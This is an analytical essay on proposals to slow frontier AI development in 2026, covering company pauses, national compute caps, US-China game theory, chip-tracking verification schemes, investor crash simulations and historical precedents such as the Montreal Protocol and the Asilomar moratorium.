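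Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise in steps, and a company would need stronger safeguards before each one. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to track a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to the article.

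Governments did less. President Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, according to UA.News. The White House agreed a voluntary accord with leading companies that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it covers oversight inside the companies, not their speed. After the Chinese president's state visit in September, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and agreed to keep talking. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which could help both governments after an accident but does not limit what either country trains.

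### What a company can do alone

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes two ways for a company to hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. The first option lasts only as long as the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, a six-week pause would use up a substantial part of one company's lead but leave very little time for safety research.

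The real delay is probably shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects that will make up for part of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, before its stock market listing, and it released new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Whatever the original dates were, Anthropic has given up some work on capabilities. UA.News reports that it has moved dozens of engineers from that work to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more employees.

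If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, the 14-day wait would take up about a ninth of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between half and three quarters. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these fractions.

Not all rivals stopped, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies might have more success if they agreed to slow down together, but they could then be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, UA.News reports.

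Evaluators embedded in AI companies could make the companies' promises easier to check. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Voluntary restraint has so far delayed scaling by weeks. It may be more useful for testing inspection methods that a law could later require.

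### What a national law could add

A law would apply to every company in the country, so none would fall behind domestic rivals by being careful, and companies would not need an agreement among themselves that might count as a cartel. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this kind of restraint because governments already impose it in other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft is safe without building any, and manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could require each company to show that its next model would be safe before training it, without taking over the model.

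Some people in the AI industry oppose the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that complicated rules favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, does not think the industry needs to slow down. His company would sell fewer chips if it did. Their business interests don't make either man wrong, but a bill would have to pass despite those interests.

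Foreign competitors would limit how long a national slowdown could last. If all American companies stopped completely, and Chinese companies were 6 to 12 months behind and kept their former pace, the world's most capable models would not improve until Chinese companies caught up and took the lead.

A cap on training compute would last longer because American models would still improve. Suppose it left American developers with 41 percent of their former pace, as in the earlier example. Their lead would shrink by 0.59 months every month, so Chinese developers would catch up in

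6 / 0.59 ≈ 10 months to 12 / 0.59 ≈ 20 months

This is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, although American developers would have used some of that time to build stronger models.

China might need more time than this, because some of its developers learn from American models through distillation and would gain less from it if those models stopped improving. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with export restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, at least in the ability to push the frontier. Matching an existing model is usually easier than being first to build a better one.

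Models with open weights create a similar deadline. Charlie_Guthmann assumed in a post that an open model would match the best closed ones within a year. A government can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but it can't recall copies already downloaded or stop a foreign company from publishing more. A national slowdown would therefore delay new dangerous abilities much more reliably than it would limit the spread of existing ones.

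### Whether two rivals could both hold back

Carlsmith argues that competition between the United States and China may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if you build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither of you rushes.

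Whether this is a stag hunt depends on how much each side values the different outcomes in which humanity survives. In this example, extinction is worth 0 to you, a world your rival leads 40, a shared world 70 and a world you lead 100. If both sides race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows your expected payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
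| You race | 50 | 33 |

Two governments could keep an agreement to slow down without much enforcement if each believed it did best by copying the other and could tell what the other was doing. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will cheat can lead it to cheat.

But these results depend on very high estimates of the risk. If you thought racing alone carried a 10 percent risk, about the median in the survey of AI experts mentioned earlier, then racing alone would be worth 90, while a shared world could never be worth more than 70. You would race whatever your rival did. You would hold back only if you thought the risk was greater or minded sharing the future less. Evidence of danger could therefore do more to help secure an agreement than better inspection could. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might refuse even an agreement that bound everyone.

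### Counting the chips

If both sides did want an agreement, they would need a way to detect cheating. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China start with chips, because only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones. *Introducing Plan A* describes three stages.

1. Inspectors from both countries monitor the chip factories, which may sell only to licensed customers.
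2. The two governments locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the manufacturers' sales records help to trace the rest. The project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
3. The governments move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors and monitoring equipment can check what the other is running.

The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore have to rely on simpler inspections until 2028 or 2029, unless governments paid for the development before signing. The employees asked the US government to do roughly this in their letter.

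The remaining 1.5 percent could still be a large number of chips. The scenario's figures imply that the world would have the equivalent of roughly 300 million H100 chips when the agreement began. If China had a tenth of them and hid 1.5 percent of its share, it would be hiding about 450,000. By Aguirre's estimate, 100,000 such chips perform 10²⁷ operations in about four months, so the hidden chips could do it in less than one. They would have to work together without anyone noticing their electricity use, which would be difficult if the government scattered them to avoid detection. But if it succeeded, finding 98.5 percent of the chips would not prevent a training run at Aguirre's limit.

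The project accepts that a government might hide this many chips, but calculates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to produce AI that could improve itself fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage. Under Carlsmith's method, a secret programme with 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would need only about four years to match a leader who had stopped. He uses the estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and the programme would need about six halvings. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would need less than two years.

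The two figures measure different things. Matching a leader who has stopped is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over one who continues, and in Plan A the licensed models keep improving until the mid-2030s. A secret programme would probably also improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry, because it would have fewer researchers and less compute for experiments. But the comparison shows a weakness of a permanent freeze, which is that anyone who cheats only has to reach a fixed level of capability, and this gets easier every year as algorithms improve.

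### A halt without permission to restart

MIRI, where Barnett works, has proposed a simpler agreement. As Carlsmith describes it, the United States and China would voluntarily join a treaty to halt further progress, then encourage other countries to join.

A halt would avoid one of the hardest problems in Plan A. If developers may train stronger models after showing that those models are safe, somebody has to examine the evidence, and that may require access to the developer's most valuable methods. Within one country, a regulator can keep those methods secret from competitors. An international agency would employ people from rival countries, so the United States would have to assume that whatever it showed the agency would reach China, and perhaps a secret Chinese programme. Inspectors enforcing a halt would only need to confirm that no forbidden training was happening.

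A halt this simple would make it harder for researchers to study how to make stronger models safe, and it would leave governments with no agreed way to end it. The limits on research that Barnett would add are also much harder to verify than limits on compute, because research can be done without an enormous data center. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was doing forbidden research anywhere would itself be frightening.

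Inspections also fail if a country expels the inspectors. Carlsmith suggests that the agreement might then have to rely on the threat of sabotage or military attack, and that countries could even build their licensed data centres where rivals could easily destroy them. This might discourage cheating, but a false alarm could start a war.

Past arms agreements suggest how long a slowdown agreement might last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the two countries fell out over Ukraine, and that the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. The project is therefore meant to finish its work within about a decade. A treaty lasting several decades would have to survive many changes of government in both countries.

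### What investors would lose

An agreement would also have to survive opposition at home. Companies are spending heavily on data centres because they expect demand for stronger models to keep growing. If a government stopped large training runs, companies could run existing models on many of the chips, but they would earn less from them, and some planned data centres would no longer be worth building.

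A private investor simulated how the American stock market would react to a two-year pause starting in 2028. In the central case, the S&P 500 immediately falls 27.8 percent and is still down 17.6 percent after a year. Frontier AI companies initially lose 69 percent of their value and chipmakers lose 56 percent. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent but recover almost all of that within a year.

The most important assumption for premise 1 is the share of AI's near-term value that depends on new training runs. The table shows the immediate fall in the index for three values of that share and three views of how central AI is to economic growth.

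| Importance of AI to growth | A quarter of value needs new training | Half | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.9% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| High | 24.6% | 31.8% | 35.9% |

Changing either assumption while holding the other at its middle value gives a fall of 22 to 32 percent. In the middle row, the fall is still 22 percent even if existing models can provide three quarters of the near-term value, so Premise 1 would make a crash milder but would not prevent one.

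The length of the pause makes little difference. The index falls by 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. Much of the loss seems to come from what investors expect after the pause. The simulation assumes that regulation will then keep progress at half its unrestricted rate, so by 2040 AI earns $26 trillion a year instead of $200 trillion. It does not allow for an overhang. If investors believed the old pace would return, they would probably sell less.

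The simulation also assumes that, without a pause, American economic growth would rise to 30 percent a year by 2040 and that share prices would already reflect this expectation. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected growth of only 3.5 percent, even with very capable AI. If investors shared that forecast, they would have far less to lose from a pause. Other assumptions are also guesses, such as a 90 percent cut in training spending and a fall in the pace of progress to one fifth, and the investor admits that some will prove wrong.

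If share prices fell by a quarter, most offices and factories would still work as they had the day before. By the earlier calculations, a short freeze would reduce output by less than half a percent a year, though shareholders would notice their losses much sooner than anyone noticed the missing output. The investor expects moderate political pressure to weaken a pause, but also expects voters who fear for their jobs to push the other way.

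Anthropic's delay is weak evidence about which side would win. The company's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was about to join a major index. Investors may also react very differently to a two-year pause that a government imposes than to a six-week delay that a company chooses.

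### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith doesn't think an international slowdown is likely, but he thinks people dismiss it too easily. Public opinion could change as AI affects more lives, and AI itself might help with monitoring. He compares the possible effort to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. He expects a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, if it tightened the limits as algorithms improved. He is much less confident that it could do so for decades.

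He worries as much about a slowdown succeeding as about it failing. An organisation powerful enough to stop the United States or China from building AI could abuse that power, especially if it also controlled the only advanced AI project. A badly designed slowdown could erase democratic countries' lead over authoritarian ones. He also thinks that giving up general, autonomous systems would mean losing more than Aguirre hopes. Amodei goes further and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would be much weaker if those states stopped too, although Amodei would still object that a pause gives up AI's benefits.

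Carlsmith's argument best supports preparing for a slowdown. Keeping track of chips and developing monitoring equipment would cost little compared with a halt, and governments could use both whether the danger proved large or small. The argument gives less reason to think governments would use them in time, since in 2026 even the companies that wanted a slower pace had managed only short pauses of their own.

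### Have people held back profitable technologies before?

Sceptics of a lasting halt often claim that societies rarely give up a profitable technology without a close substitute. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful environmental treaty, fits this claim. It committed governments to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were valuable in refrigerators and spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. Governments later agreed to end almost all production. Chemical companies could make other gases that did the same work, and they expected to profit from selling them. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it.

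Biologists have held back a technology that had no substitute, but only for about seven months. In July 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Laboratories generally complied. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules based on each experiment's risk. The pause involved a small profession whose members mostly knew one another, and hardly anyone lost money because there was no biotechnology industry yet.

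Two cases can't establish a general rule, and Carlsmith gives examples of longer bans. Governments forbid research on chemical and biological weapons, although these never had much of a commercial market. But the two cases illustrate the difference between delaying scaling and replacing it. The biologists needed no substitute because they expected to resume their work, while the makers of CFCs gave up their product for good and had something else to sell.

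Frontier AI has far more money behind it than genetic engineering had in 1974. UA.News reports that Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Even a short pause would therefore need more than the goodwill that was enough for the biologists. A lasting halt would need a substitute for stronger language models, just as the Montreal Protocol needed gases to replace CFCs, and neither narrow systems nor the new designs for general AI can yet do the work of those models. Governments could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country outside the agreement, much as the Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined.
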